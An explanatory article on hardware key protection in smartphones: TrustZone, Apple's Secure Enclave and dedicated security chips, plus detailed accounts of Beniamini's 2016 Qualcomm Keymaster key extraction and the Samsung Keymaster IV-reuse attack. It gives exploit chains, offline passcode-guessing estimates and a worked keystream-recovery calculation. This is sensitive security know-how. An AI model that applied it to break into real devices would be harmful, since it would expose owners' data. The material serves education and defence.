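# Attacks on smartphone secure enclaves and TrustZone trusted execution environments

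## How phones keep secrets from their own operating system

Modern smartphones keep their most sensitive secrets in a protected part of the hardware that the operating system should not be able to read. These include the keys that encrypt the owner's files, the data for checking a passcode or fingerprint, and payment credentials. Apple calls its protected part the Secure Enclave and has built one into every iPhone since the 5s in 2013. Android phones generally rely on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors, and some models add a dedicated security chip. An isolated place to run sensitive code is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

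Phones need a protected area for keys because their main operating systems are too large to defend completely. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide for system designers, warns that a full software stack of Linux and many apps has so many points of attack that it stays vulnerable despite efforts to secure it. Malware may take over the operating system through a browser flaw, and a thief or a police laboratory may try to do the same to a locked phone through its charging port. The keys are meant to stay secret in either case. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) tests whether protected keys on Samsung phones stay secret once an attacker controls Android. Google's own rules for manufacturers, in the Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials*, require isolation that blocks every route from the operating system into the protected area, including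 direct memory access, in which another component reads memory without going through the processor.

Protecting keys is a narrower job than protecting data. Once the owner has unlocked the phone, the operating system can read messages and photos, and so can malware that controls it. Apple (2026) explains in its platform security guide that the key for most third-party app data stays in memory from the first unlock after a restart, even while the screen is locked. Malware can also ask the protected hardware to use a key without seeing the key. The hardware should still prevent an attacker from taking a copy of the key or making unlimited guesses at the passcode.

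### TrustZone: one processor, two worlds

TrustZone reached Arm's application processors, the kind that run a phone's main operating system, in 2003, according to Mann in *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization*. It lets each core switch between two states, called the normal world and the secure world, instead of adding a second processor. The normal world runs Android and its apps, while the secure world runs a small kernel and a handful of trusted applications. A trusted application is a small signed program with one job, such as managing keys. The secure kernel comes from the chip designer, the phone maker or a specialist firm. Shakevsky and colleagues list three on Samsung phones: Qualcomm's QSEE, Trustonic's Kinibi and Samsung's own TEEGRIS.

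When a banking app signs a payment with a protected key, the request goes through Android to a driver in its kernel, which places a message in memory that both worlds can access. The driver then executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call, and the core jumps into the secure monitor, the most privileged code on the chip. The monitor saves the core's register values, flips the bit that selects the world, and loads the secure world's values. The secure kernel passes the message to the key-managing trusted application (Keymaster on older Android versions, KeyMint on newer ones), which produces the signature. The core then switches back, and the app receives the signature without ever handling the key.

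Both worlds use the same memory chips, so the hardware keeps their contents apart by attaching a label to every physical address. Arm compares this label to one extra address bit. Code in the normal world can only produce addresses with the normal label. A memory controller divides the phone's main memory into regions and blocks requests with the wrong label. The caches, the small fast memories next to the cores, hold data from both worlds and use the same labels to keep it separate. Graphics processors, modems and other components also read memory, so the chip designer has to give each of them the right label.

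This arrangement is cheap and fast, but it creates security risks. The barrier doesn't stop the secure world from reading all of Android's memory, so a flaw in the secure kernel exposes far more than keys. The shared cores and caches may also leak information through timing, which is known as a side channel. An attacker who controls Android can also write to the memory that holds the messages. Arm tells developers to assume that any request from the normal world might be malicious, so every trusted application must process hostile input without making a mistake.

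Android also decides when the secure world runs, so an attacker who controls Android can stop the secure world from working. Arm accepts this in typical designs on the grounds that a blocked service leaks nothing.

### A second processor on the same chip

Apple's Secure Enclave has its own processor, separate from the application processor that runs iOS. Both are on the same system-on-chip (SoC), the piece of silicon that holds most of the phone's logic. The Secure Enclave also has its own encryption hardware and its own operating system, sepOS, which Apple built on a very small kernel from the L4 family. iOS communicates with it through a mailbox and shared buffers, according to *Secure Enclave Processor (SEP)*, notes from Asahi Linux, a volunteer project that brings Linux to Apple's computers.

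The Secure Enclave keeps its working data in the phone's ordinary memory chips, so Apple encrypts it. Each time the phone starts, the enclave generates a random key, and a hardware engine uses it to encrypt every block the enclave writes and to attach an authentication tag. If a block comes back with the wrong tag, the enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts. From the A11 chip of 2017 onward, the engine also detects when someone has replaced a block with an older version, whose tag would otherwise pass the check.

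On an iPhone, the application processor runs iOS and can open encrypted files without access to their unencrypted keys. A dedicated encryption engine sits between the phone's flash storage and its memory. At startup, the Secure Enclave sends this engine a temporary key over separate wires. It then gives iOS each file's key, encrypted with the temporary key. When iOS opens a file, it passes the encrypted file key to the engine, and only the engine can decrypt it.

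Giving the enclave its own processor removes the side channels that depend on hostile software sharing a core with its target. Apple also describes circuits that monitor the enclave's voltage and clock and halt it when either leaves the safe range. These circuits defend against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip with a pulse so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. But the enclave still relies on the main processor to assign its memory at startup, through the bootloader, and to deliver the sepOS image it runs.

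### A chip of its own

Google went further with the Pixel 3 in 2018 and put security functions on a separate chip, Titan M. In *Building a Titan*, Google engineers Modadugu and Richardson (2018) describe a small Arm Cortex-M3 processor with 64 kilobytes of working memory and its own permanent storage and encryption hardware. It shares no processor, cache or memory with the rest of the phone. They argue that this makes attacks such as Spectre and Rowhammer, which exploit unplanned interactions inside shared components, nearly impossible. Wires run directly from the phone's side buttons to Titan M, so malware cannot fake the button press that confirms a transaction. Google still builds phones this way, and its *The Pixel 11 series*, from August 2026, introduces a successor called Titan M3.

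Samsung's Knox Vault, available in selected phones from the Galaxy S21 onward, has its processor on the SoC, like the Secure Enclave, but its storage on a separate chip. Samsung's document *Knox Vault* lists detectors for abnormal temperature, voltage glitches and laser light, and the storage chip wipes itself if its own monitor detects an attack. Newer iPhones also have a separate storage chip, which counts passcode attempts.

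These phones use a dedicated chip in addition to TrustZone. Android can keep an app's keys in the TEE or in the dedicated chip, and it calls the second option StrongBox. Like a trusted application, Titan M still has to accept commands from a main processor that an attacker may control, and a mistake in handling one of those commands can undo the benefit of a separate chip.

### Signed boot and fused keys

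All of these designs depend on the protected processor running only the manufacturer's code, which the phone establishes through a chain of checks at startup. The first code to run is the boot ROM, which the factory fixes in the silicon. It loads the next piece of software from storage and checks its digital signature against a public key that is either in the ROM or matches a fingerprint stored on the chip. If the signature is valid, that software runs and checks the next piece, and so on up to the secure kernel and the main operating system. The Secure Enclave and Titan M each run a separate chain from their own boot code. If sepOS fails its check, the Secure Enclave's boot ROM (SEPROM) should block any use of the enclave until the chip resets.

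Nothing checks the boot ROM. No one can rewrite it, which protects it from attackers but also means the manufacturer can't fix a flaw in it during the phone's lifetime.

A valid signature also doesn't expire by itself. In a rollback attack, an attacker loads old, correctly signed software to bring back a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. One defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. If version 4 of the firmware fixed a flaw and raised the counter, the phone will refuse version 3. Apple's defence uses a server. When an iPhone installs an update, it asks Apple for a new signature specific to its chip, and the server can refuse to sign old versions.

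With signed boot, whoever holds the signing key could write firmware that reveals the secrets. Google tried to limit this power on Titan M. Modadugu and Richardson say that even Google cannot install new firmware on the chip without the owner's cooperation.

Phones also rely on a secret key in each chip. The key is a random number stored during manufacturing in one-time-programmable memory, typically tiny fuses that nobody can reset. Apple calls its version the UID key. Since the A9 chip of 2015, the Secure Enclave has generated this number itself during manufacturing, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy. Software on the enclave can use the encryption hardware to encrypt or decrypt data with the UID key, but it cannot read the key. Arm explains that every chip needs a different key because, if all phones shared one, breaking a single phone would break them all.

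Apple's chips carry a GID key, which is shared by all chips of the same model. It decrypts firmware and doesn't protect any individual owner's data. The Secure Enclave and the application processor have different GID keys, so, as Asahi Linux points out, a flaw in the application processor's startup code doesn't let anyone decrypt sepOS.

Because the fused key is permanent, phones encrypt files with random keys instead. They store those keys in encrypted form, in a hierarchy with the fused key at its root. Someone who removes the storage chip gets only encrypted data and encrypted keys. Erasing the phone is also quick, since destroying one small key makes all the data that depends on it unreadable.

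### Why a short passcode can protect a phone

A thief who has the phone also has its fused UID key, so the owner's passcode has to contribute something that is not in the phone. Apple mixes the passcode with the UID key in a long, repetitive calculation, and the result unlocks the keys to the files. Because the UID key cannot leave the chip, an attacker has to test every guess on that phone and cannot use other computers to speed up the search.

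Apple sets the length of the calculation so that one attempt takes about 80 milliseconds. The owner won't notice the wait. For an attacker it adds up, but how much depends heavily on the passcode:

| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try all of them at 80 ms each | Chance that ten guesses find a random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 22 hours | 1 in 100,000 |
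| Six lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years | 1 in 218 million |

An attacker would need half these times on average. The slow calculation therefore protects a good alphanumeric password but barely protects the numeric codes that many people use. Those codes depend almost entirely on the enforced delays and the maximum number of tries. On current iPhones, Apple imposes a one-minute wait after the fourth wrong code, and the waits grow to eight hours after the ninth, so ten guesses take over twelve hours. After the tenth, the phone locks and needs a connection to a computer, unless the owner has chosen to have it erase itself instead. The Secure Enclave enforces the delays, and restarting the phone only starts the current wait again.

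Android gets a similar result by storing a long random secret for each user in secure hardware, which releases it only in exchange for the right passcode, within the guess limit. The Android Open Source Project's *Weaver* describes this interface, which can run on a dedicated chip or in a TrustZone TEE. Android needs both the passcode and the released secret to unlock the user's data. An attacker who controls Android can't get around this by setting a new passcode. According to the Android Open Source Project, in the older Gatekeeper system, which checks passwords in the TEE, enrolling a new password without the old one makes the keys tied to the old one useless.

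Android's limits on passcode guesses were loose until recently. A phone that met the minimum rules of Android 16 could allow 110 guesses in a day and 1,800 in five years. That is too many because people don't choose their codes at random. The Android Open Source Project cites research in which 100 guesses, starting with the most popular choices, found 16.2% of real PINs and 35.5% of unlock patterns. The same number of guesses would find only 1% of random four-digit codes. The default policy since QPR2, a later release of Android 16, allows 12 guesses in the first day and none after 20 wrong ones.

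Some older phones cannot receive this policy in their secure hardware, so Google also offers a version that runs in Android itself. This version should slow down a thief who types codes on the screen. It protects much less against an attacker who already controls Android and can send guesses straight to the secure hardware, where the looser limit still applies.

### How far a break can reach

News reports tend to describe any successful attack on this hardware as a break. The results differ a great deal, and it helps to separate five of them, roughly from least to most serious:

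1. Reading the firmware. This reveals no user's data. It lets outsiders study the code and look for flaws, which Apple's encryption of sepOS otherwise makes difficult.
2. Running code in one trusted application. The attacker gets whatever that program can reach. In the program that manages keys, this may be enough to expose them. In one that handles copy-protected video, the attacker probably needs another flaw to get any further.
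3. Running code in the secure operating system or its boot ROM. The attacker now controls the software that is supposed to enforce the rules. If that software also enforces the guess limit, a four-digit code on an iPhone falls in the 13 minutes worked out above. An update can repair a flaw in the operating system but not one in the boot ROM.
4. Taking out device keys. With a copy of the key that ties the passcode to the chip, an attacker can leave the phone behind and guess on other machines. A thousand processors, each only as fast as the phone's own hardware, would get through every six-digit code in 80 seconds. If the stolen key is the fused one, no update can replace it.
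5. Forging attestations. An attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about what the device is and what software it runs, which a bank's server, for example, might demand before it trusts a phone. Here the victim is whoever relies on the statement, and the phone's owner may well be the attacker.

An attacker doesn't have to achieve these in order. A mistake in how a trusted application encrypts keys can expose those keys even if the attacker runs no code in the secure world, and someone with a leaked signing key can forge attestations without attacking a phone's defences.

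The seriousness of an attack also depends on the access it requires. Remote attackers, who have only a network connection or a malicious app, are the most dangerous because they can use the same attack on millions of phones. They usually have to get past several barriers. On a TrustZone phone, ordinary apps cannot execute the instruction that calls the secure world, and their requests pass through Android's own services first. Many published attacks therefore start from root access, or full control of the main operating system. This is a reasonable starting point because the hardware is meant to protect secrets even from an attacker with that control.

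Attacks that require physical possession of a phone range from plugging in a cable for a few minutes to removing chips and firing a laser at them. These attacks don't scale to millions of phones, but a police laboratory may only care about one. The laboratory can also keep that phone for years, so the total number of passcode guesses the phone allows matters as much as the delay between them.

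## The extraction of Qualcomm's disk-encryption keys in 2016

In 2016, Gal Beniamini, an independent security researcher, extracted the keys used for Android's disk encryption from a phone with a Qualcomm processor. Anyone with those keys and a copy of the phone's storage can guess the owner's passcode on other computers, where there is no limit on guesses. Beniamini exploited two software flaws, both of which updates could fix. But the flaws exposed the keys only because of the design of Qualcomm's key-management program, which was much harder to change.

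### From Android into the TrustZone kernel

Android allows only four of its own system processes to use the driver that sends messages to QSEE, Qualcomm's secure operating system. One of them is mediaserver, which plays audio and video. In a May 2016 post on the blog Bits Please, Beniamini assumed that the attacker already controlled mediaserver, so a real attacker would first have had to exploit a separate flaw in Android itself. The Register (2016) suggested that an attacker could do this through a malicious app or a text message that exploited Stagefright, Android's media-handling software.

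Beniamini used mediaserver to attack the trusted application for Widevine, a system that decrypts copy-protected video. The application was fairly complex, and Widevine ran on more than two billion devices. It accepted about 70 commands, and Beniamini noticed that the phone's own software never used one group of them. A function in that group, PRDiagVerifyProvisioning, copied data from the incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory. It took the length of the copy from the message and didn't check that the data would fit. An oversized message therefore overwrote adjacent memory, and Beniamini used this, in several steps, to take control of the application.

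The Android Open Source Project (2016) rated the flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2015-6639, critical in its January 2016 bulletin and confirmed that it allowed a privileged Android program to run code inside TrustZone. Beniamini could now read QSEE's encrypted file system and extract the keys for protected video. He could also take over Android's kernel without finding a flaw in it, because QSEE programs can write to Android's memory.

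Beniamini still could not read the disk-encryption keys, which belonged to Keymaster, another trusted application. His May post had suggested that trusted applications could read each other's memory, but he later reported that the hardware blocked such attempts and crashed the program that made them.

Beniamini got past this barrier with a second flaw, CVE-2016-2431. Trusted applications call the TrustZone kernel for services such as encryption, and they often supply the address where the kernel should write the result. The kernel should check that this address belongs to the calling application. Otherwise, an application can supply an address in the kernel's own memory and make the kernel overwrite its own data. Beniamini went through the requests that QSEE's kernel handles and found that it skipped this check in all of them.

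The May 2016 bulletin from the Android Open Source Project (2016) confirms that the flaw allowed code execution in the TrustZone kernel and lists the Nexus 5, Nexus 6, Nexus 7 (2013) and Android One among the devices that received a fix. *QSEE TrustZone Kernel Integer Overflow Vulnerability* (Rosenberg, 2014) had described an earlier flaw in the same kernel on a wide variety of Android devices.

Controlling the kernel let Beniamini control every trusted application. A hardware unit still prevented even the kernel from changing its own code, but the unit left one fairly large region uncovered, apparently by mistake. He put a short routine there and made Keymaster run it the next time Android requested a new key. The routine copied Keymaster's secret keys into memory that Android could read.

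### How Android 5 encrypted the disk

From version 5.0, Android encrypted all of a user's data by default with a single random key, here called the disk key. The phone stored only an encrypted copy of it, in a small area called the crypto footer. To decrypt that copy, the phone needed the owner's passcode. The Android Open Source Project's *Full-disk encryption* sets out the calculation:

1. Android puts the passcode and a stored random value, the salt, through scrypt, a function that deliberately uses a lot of time and memory. The result is a 32-byte value, IK1.
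2. Android pads IK1 with zeros to 256 bytes, and Keymaster signs it with a private key. The signature is IK2.
3. Android puts IK2 and the salt through scrypt again, which gives another 32-byte value, IK3.
4. Half of IK3 serves as the key that decrypts the disk key. The other half is the starting value that this type of encryption requires.

As a formula:

IK3 = scrypt( sign( pad( scrypt(passcode, salt) ) ), salt )

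Google added the signature in Android 5.0 to force every guess to go through the phone, which imposes delays and prompts the user to wipe it after 30 wrong passcodes. Earlier versions used only the passcode, the salt and a stretching function, so anyone who copied the storage could test passcodes on a computer. Computing the signature requires the private key, which only Keymaster on that phone should be able to use.

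Keymaster encrypts each key it creates and hands it to Android as a package called a key blob, rather than storing the key itself. To get a signature, Android passes the blob back to Keymaster, which decrypts the key and signs with it. The blob for disk encryption is in the crypto footer, next to the encrypted disk key. Beniamini extracted the two keys inside Keymaster that this scheme depends on, one for encrypting the blobs and one for detecting tampering with them.

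### Guessing on other computers

With Keymaster's encryption key, an attacker can open the blob, take out the private key and carry out all four steps on any computer. The footer also stores the result of putting IK3 through scrypt once more, which Android uses to tell a wrong password from a damaged disk. An attacker can check each guess against that value, so they need only the footer, not the rest of the encrypted data. Beniamini published scripts that do this. In Bits Please's *Extracting Qualcomm's KeyMaster Keys* (2016), he used them with a word list to recover the password "secret" from his own Nexus 6.

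Nikolay Elenkov (2014), in *Revisiting Android disk encryption*, measured how fast a desktop computer could guess PINs against a footer from Android 4.4, which used scrypt once and had no signature. The computer, which had a 3.5 GHz Intel Core i7, tried 1,235 PINs in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, or about 4.3 per second. A preview of Android 5 had the same scrypt settings. A guess against Android 5 takes three rounds of scrypt, including the one for the check value, and a signature that adds little time, so the same computer would make about 1.45 guesses per second.

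| Passcode | Time to try all of them on one computer | On 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 1.9 hours | 7 seconds |
| Six digits | 8 days | 11.5 minutes |
| Six lowercase letters and digits | 48 years | 17 days |

One such computer is slower than an iPhone, which needs about 80 milliseconds per guess, but the attacker can make unlimited guesses and add more computers to speed up the search. A serious attacker would also guess faster than these figures suggest, since Elenkov described his script as not particularly efficient. In the comments under Beniamini's post, the developer of hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program, offered to add support for the attack.

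Extracting the Keymaster keys left Android 5 protected only by scrypt and the passcode, roughly as Android 4.4 had been. That was still much better than Android 4.3, which used a key-stretching function that graphics processors can compute very quickly. Elenkov used a laptop to try more than 20,000 passcodes per second against Android 4.3 and found a six-digit PIN in under ten seconds.

A long random password would still have kept the data safe, as Beniamini told readers. But Android used the same password for the disk and the lock screen, and few people want to type a long one every time they unlock their phone.

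### Why software could read the key

Qualcomm's chips contain a fused key, which Beniamini calls the SHK. As far as he knew, software could not read it. Keymaster could have had the encryption hardware protect the blobs with the SHK directly. Instead, it derived its two keys from the SHK and some fixed text, and kept them in its own memory like any other data.

From that point on, the secrecy of the keys depended on the software, and a flaw in Keymaster or the TrustZone kernel was enough to expose them. Beniamini wrote that "the key derivation is not hardware bound". The SHK still made the keys different on every phone, so an attacker had to extract them from the phone that held the data. After one extraction, the attacker no longer needed the phone.

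Software can use Apple's UID key but not read it, so even an attacker who controls all the software on an iPhone and removes the delays between guesses has to make every guess on that phone. Trying every six-character passcode of lowercase letters and digits this way takes 5.5 years. With an extracted Qualcomm key, a thousand computers can try them all in 17 days. A four-digit code can be guessed quickly either way once the delays are gone.

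When a reader asked how sure outsiders could be that nobody can read the UID key, Beniamini pointed to Apple's security guide and to an inspection of the encryption engine that he recalled another researcher making. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told the technology site Ars Technica that extracting the key would take "an electron microscope or something like that". In the same article, which MacSurfer reproduces, the security consultant Dan Guido said that Apple's Secure Enclave exchanges simple messages with the rest of the phone, while Android gave its disk-encryption key to complicated software that could have bugs.

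Beniamini suggested to Qualcomm that Keymaster use the SHK or another hardware key directly, but he noted three difficulties. Other parts of the system also relied on the SHK, and letting callers encrypt data of their choice with it would weaken those parts. Many apps depended on Keymaster's existing behaviour. Keymaster also could not distinguish disk-encryption requests from others, so Qualcomm couldn't easily change its behaviour for those requests alone.

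A reader proposed the simpler repair of changing the fixed text so that every phone gets new keys. Beniamini answered that an attacker in control of Keymaster could derive keys from the new text as well. He preferred to replace the signature in step 2 with an operation inside the encryption hardware. That would have required changing Android itself, which used one encryption scheme for phones from all manufacturers. He told The Register that phones with other companies' chips might therefore have the same weakness, although he had shown it only on Qualcomm's.

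### What a phone maker could do

Because TrustZone software can read the key, anyone who can sign that software can also obtain the key. Beniamini pointed out that a phone maker could write and sign a version that reveals the Keymaster keys, then install it on a seized phone. The police could then guess the passcode on their own computers. This method doesn't require a security flaw or getting past the lock screen.

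Beniamini first wrote that Qualcomm could do this too. Qualcomm disputed this, saying that only the manufacturers can sign such software, and he corrected the post and apologised. A government would therefore have fewer companies to pressure, but phone owners are still not protected if the manufacturer cooperates.

The question mattered in 2016 because of the dispute between Apple and the FBI over an iPhone 5c used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. That model enforced the delays between guesses purely in software, so Apple could have signed a version of iOS without them, which would have let the FBI try passcodes quickly on the phone. But Apple could not have signed software that reads out the UID key. A maker of Qualcomm-based phones could have given investigators the equivalent keys, which would have let them run the search on other computers with no limit on computing power.

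### Patches, downgrades and the number of phones at risk

Google released a fix for the Widevine flaw in January 2016 and one for the kernel flaw in May, before Beniamini published his key-extraction code at the end of June. When Beniamini reported the Widevine flaw in 2015, Google told him that Qualcomm had already found it internally, but the fix had not reached Google's Nexus phones. He also found the flaw in software for other manufacturers' phones from the same period.

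Many owners then waited for their manufacturer or mobile operator to pass the updates on. The most widely quoted figures come from Duo Security, a company that makes a login app, and they don't agree:

- Duo told Ars Technica that an estimated 37% of the Android phones using its app were still open to the attack.
- Duo Security's *More Than Half of Android Phones Vulnerable to Encryption Bypass Attacks* gives the share without the January patch, in an analysis made some weeks earlier, as 60%.
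- BetaNews' *More than half of Android phones are vulnerable to encryption bypass* (2016) reports Duo's figure after the keys post as 57%.

These figures all come from phones with Duo's app, many of which belong to companies' employees. SecurityWeek applied the 57% to all Android devices, which the data can't support. The published code also might not work on an unpatched phone. Beniamini wrote it for the Nexus 6, and readers who tried it on a Nexus 6P and a Moto G failed. According to Beniamini, the Nexus 5X and 6P never had the flaws. The figures are better evidence of how slowly Android updates spread than of how many phones a thief could have opened.

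Installing the patch didn't necessarily protect the keys. Because the fused key never changes, an attacker could copy the encrypted storage of a patched phone, load an older, validly signed version of the TrustZone software and extract the keys by exploiting the old flaws. Even if this erased the phone, the attacker would still have the copy. Qualcomm replied that manufacturers can switch on protection against rollback in its chips. Beniamini said that the Nexus phones didn't use it, so that owners could install any official version of Android, and that many other manufacturers didn't use it either. He returned to the problem in 2017.

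The evidence that a downgrade would expose a patched phone's data is less complete. Beniamini reported that he could return a patched Nexus 6 to its vulnerable state, but a reader who extracted the keys from old software and tried them on a footer created by Android 6 got an error. Beniamini found the same fixed text in the newer Keymaster, which suggests that the keys had not changed. He suspected that a new blob format caused the error, but the discussion under his post doesn't confirm this. The attack should still work in principle because the fused key doesn't change, although an attacker may have needed to adapt the tools.

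### File-based encryption and later flaws

Android has since replaced full-disk encryption with file-based encryption, which arrived with Android 7.0 in 2016. Synacktiv's *THCON22 Android Encryption* (2022) dates the requirement to use it on new devices to Android 10. File-based encryption uses different keys for different files, so some system data is available as soon as the phone starts, while the owner's private files stay encrypted until someone enters the passcode. The Android Open Source Project presents this mainly as a convenience, because alarms and accessibility features can work before the first unlock, which full-disk encryption prevented.

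TrustZone remained part of the process after the change. By default, Gatekeeper still checks the passcode in the TEE and slows repeated guesses, as Rossi Bellom and Melotti (2023) describe. If the passcode is right, Gatekeeper issues a signed token, which Keymaster accepts as permission to use the key that protects the user's random secret. Qualcomm's *File Based Encryption Enhancements* (2019) shows the same arrangement, in which the check uses a key unique to the device.

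An attacker who controls the TrustZone kernel controls both of these programs, and so can probably get around the guess limit. Whether the attacker can then move the guessing to other computers depends, as it did in 2016, on whether software can read the keys or only use them. Android's rules allow both designs. The Android Open Source Project's *Data Storage Encryption*, from Android 12, requires the storage keys to depend on a hardware-backed key store, which must itself depend on the phone's hardware root of trust. Keymaster in a TrustZone environment counts as hardware-backed. Phones that keep the random secret in a dedicated security chip are better protected, because controlling TrustZone doesn't give an attacker control of that chip.

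Researchers have also continued to find flaws in the program that Beniamini attacked first. Zhao (2021), in *Wideshears*, broke the Widevine trusted application on a Pixel 4 XL, which runs QTEE, the successor to QSEE. In May 2023 a public report described another Widevine buffer overflow, CVE-2022-48335, in PRDiagVerifyProvisioning, the same function Beniamini had exploited. GCVE's record of the original flaw, *CVE-2015-6639* (2016), now links to the newer report. An attacker would still need a way from Widevine into the kernel or Keymaster to reach the storage keys, as in 2016.

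## The encryption mistake in Samsung's key store

In 2021, Shakevsky and two colleagues at Tel Aviv University extracted keys from Samsung's Galaxy phones without running code inside TrustZone, which Beniamini had needed to do to take keys from a Qualcomm phone. They found that Samsung's version of Keymaster would encrypt two keys in exactly the same way if Android requested it. An attacker who knew one of the keys could then work out the other with simple arithmetic.

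The mistake was in Keymaster, not in the secure operating system underneath. The researchers examined 26 firmware releases from between 2018 and 2021 for the Galaxy S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21. Apart from the S8, the phones had nearly the same Keymaster code, whether they ran Qualcomm's QSEE, Trustonic's Kinibi or Samsung's TEEGRIS.

### What a key blob contains

Samsung's Keymaster, like Qualcomm's, stores its encrypted key blobs in Android because secure hardware usually has little permanent storage. Malware that controls Android can copy every blob on the phone, but it shouldn't be able to decrypt them.

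The encrypted part of a Samsung blob holds the key and the rules for its use, such as "signing only" or "only after a fingerprint check". A readable part holds what Keymaster needs for decryption, including the initialization vector (IV). The IV is a number that makes each encryption come out differently even when the encryption key is the same. It doesn't have to be secret, but it must never repeat with the same encryption key.

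Samsung encrypts each blob with a wrapping key, which the phone derives from the chip's fused key and a value called the salt:

wrapping key = KDF(fused key, salt)

blob = AES-GCM(wrapping key, IV, the app's key and its rules)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a calculation that turns one secret into many. Keymaster can't read the fused key, and on phones with TEEGRIS the encryption hardware gives it the wrapping key only when the data is longer than 4,096 bytes. In this respect Samsung did better than Qualcomm, whose Keymaster kept the key for all its blobs in ordinary memory.

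The salt determines how many blobs share a wrapping key. On the S8, Samsung computed it from a fixed string and two values that Android supplies, the application ID and application data, so all of an app's keys could share a wrapping key. The S9 added information about the phone's state, such as whether it was rooted, but this doesn't vary between keys. On the S10, Samsung added a 16-byte random number that TrustZone generates for every blob, so each blob has its own wrapping key.

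Sharing a wrapping key is safe as long as Keymaster picks a new IV every time. But from the S9 onward, Keymaster let the caller choose the IV through an undocumented option. The S8, the oldest phone in the study, was the only one that resisted the attack, because its Keymaster ignored that option.

### Why a repeated IV exposes the key

AES is a standard cipher, and GCM is a way of using it on messages of any length. In this mode, AES never encrypts the message directly. It encrypts the IV together with a counter, which produces a stream of random-looking bytes called the keystream. GCM then combines the keystream with the message using XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

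ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ keystream

Applying the same keystream to the ciphertext restores the plaintext. The keystream depends only on the wrapping key and the IV. If two messages are encrypted with the same key and IV, anyone who knows the plaintext and ciphertext of one can calculate the keystream and use it to decrypt the other.

To obtain a known plaintext, the attacker has Keymaster import a key of the attacker's own choosing, which is a normal Keymaster function. The attacker supplies the IV from the victim's blob and the same application values. Here is the calculation for one byte, in hexadecimal:

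1. The attacker's key contains the byte 41, and the matching byte of its blob is 9C. The keystream byte is 41 ⊕ 9C = DD.
2. The byte in the same position of the victim's blob is 6E. The victim's plaintext byte is 6E ⊕ DD = B3.

The same steps recover the rest of the key if the imported key is long enough. The attacker never learns the wrapping key or the fused key. GCM attaches a tag that reveals tampering, but the tag doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker doesn't change the victim's blob.

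Shakevsky and colleagues recovered AES keys this way, along with private keys for RSA and ECDSA, two common signature methods. Every blob created on the S9 was vulnerable.

### Making newer phones create old blobs

The random number in the salt should have protected the S10, S20 and S21. An attacker could still repeat an IV on these phones, but the wrapping key would be different, and so would the keystream.

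However, Samsung had left the S8's method in the newer Keymaster. The researchers found nothing in Android that used it, but a caller could select it by adding a version number to the request. An attacker who controlled Android could add that number to every request for a new key. Keymaster would then create blobs without the random number, and the IV attack would work again.

| Phone | Random number in the salt by default | Caller can choose the IV | Keys an attacker could extract |
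|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S8 | No | No | None |
| Galaxy S9 | No | Yes | All |
| Galaxy S10, S20, S21 | Yes | Yes | Those created after the attacker took control |

Keys that already existed on a newer phone stayed safe, because the downgrade affected only how Keymaster created blobs. But a weak blob could stay weak after the attacker lost control of Android, because when Keymaster re-encrypted old blobs after a system update, it copied the old version number along with the other settings. Samsung told the researchers that it intended this behaviour, since no blobs of the old type should have existed on those phones.

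The S20 and S21 also offer StrongBox, which keeps keys in a dedicated security chip, but this didn't protect the keys that apps kept in the TrustZone Keymaster. Shakevsky and colleagues argue that a separate chip would not fix this kind of design flaw. Their extractions all target the Keymaster, so they don't show that anyone could take keys out of the chip.

### Logging in with a copied key

An attacker who controls Android can already ask Keymaster to use many of the phone's keys. A copy of a key is more useful because Keymaster can't enforce the rules on how it is used. The attacker can sign a payment without the owner's fingerprint, and can keep using the key after losing access to the phone. The researchers give the example of a border search, in which an official has the phone only briefly.

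They demonstrated this on WebAuthn, part of the FIDO2 standard for logging in to websites without a password. When someone registers with a site, the phone creates a pair of keys. It sends the site the public key and an attestation that the private key was created in secure hardware. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the phone signs it after the owner confirms. Logging in should therefore require both the phone and its owner.

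On a Galaxy S10, the researchers forced the new login key into an old-style blob during registration and extracted the private key. They then logged in with a modified app that signed the challenge itself, and approved a transaction the same way. They used a sample app and a demonstration server from StrongKey, which makes FIDO software, rather than a real bank or shop. But they registered with an unmodified app, and the server accepted the attestation. Other sites that relied on the same attestation would probably have accepted it too.

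The second target was Google's Secure Key Import, which lets a server send a secret to a phone without exposing it to Android. It works in three steps:

1. Keymaster creates an RSA key pair and an attestation for it.
2. The server checks the attestation and encrypts its secret with the public key.
3. Keymaster decrypts the secret with the private key and puts it in a new blob.

On an S9, an attacker could open the final blob directly. The newer phones don't let the caller choose the blob type in step 3, so the researchers downgraded the RSA key in step 1. With its private key, they could decrypt the secret the server sent. They demonstrated this on the S10 and S21. Google Pay uses Secure Key Import for some of its keys, although the researchers don't report an attack on Google Pay.

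The attestation was genuine in both cases, because Keymaster had created the key inside TrustZone. But the certificate didn't show how Keymaster had encrypted the blob. It gave the phone's security patch level, but the same software included both the safe and unsafe methods, so a server couldn't use the patch level to tell which one Keymaster had used.

### What the attacker needed and what Samsung repaired

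The attack requires enough control of Android to read the blobs and send requests to Keymaster. Root access is sufficient but may not be necessary. The researchers rooted their own test phones, but Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool write on the page for their research tool, *Keybuster*, that compromising one system service with access to TrustZone should be enough. The attack on WebAuthn also assumes that the attacker gains this control without unlocking the bootloader, the software that starts Android, because the attestation would reveal an unlocked bootloader. Attackers have taken over Android phones remotely without unlocking it.

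Shakevsky and colleagues estimated that about 100 million phones were affected. The estimate is based on a Wikipedia list of best-selling phones, so it counts phones sold rather than phones still in use. It also covers only the flagship models, but Samsung's list of devices with the S9's flaw includes cheaper phones and tablets such as the Galaxy J7 Duo and Tab S4.

Samsung rated both flaws as high severity and fixed them with software updates:

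| Flaw | Reported | Patch | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-25444, the repeated IV | May 2021 | August 2021 | Callers can no longer choose the IV |
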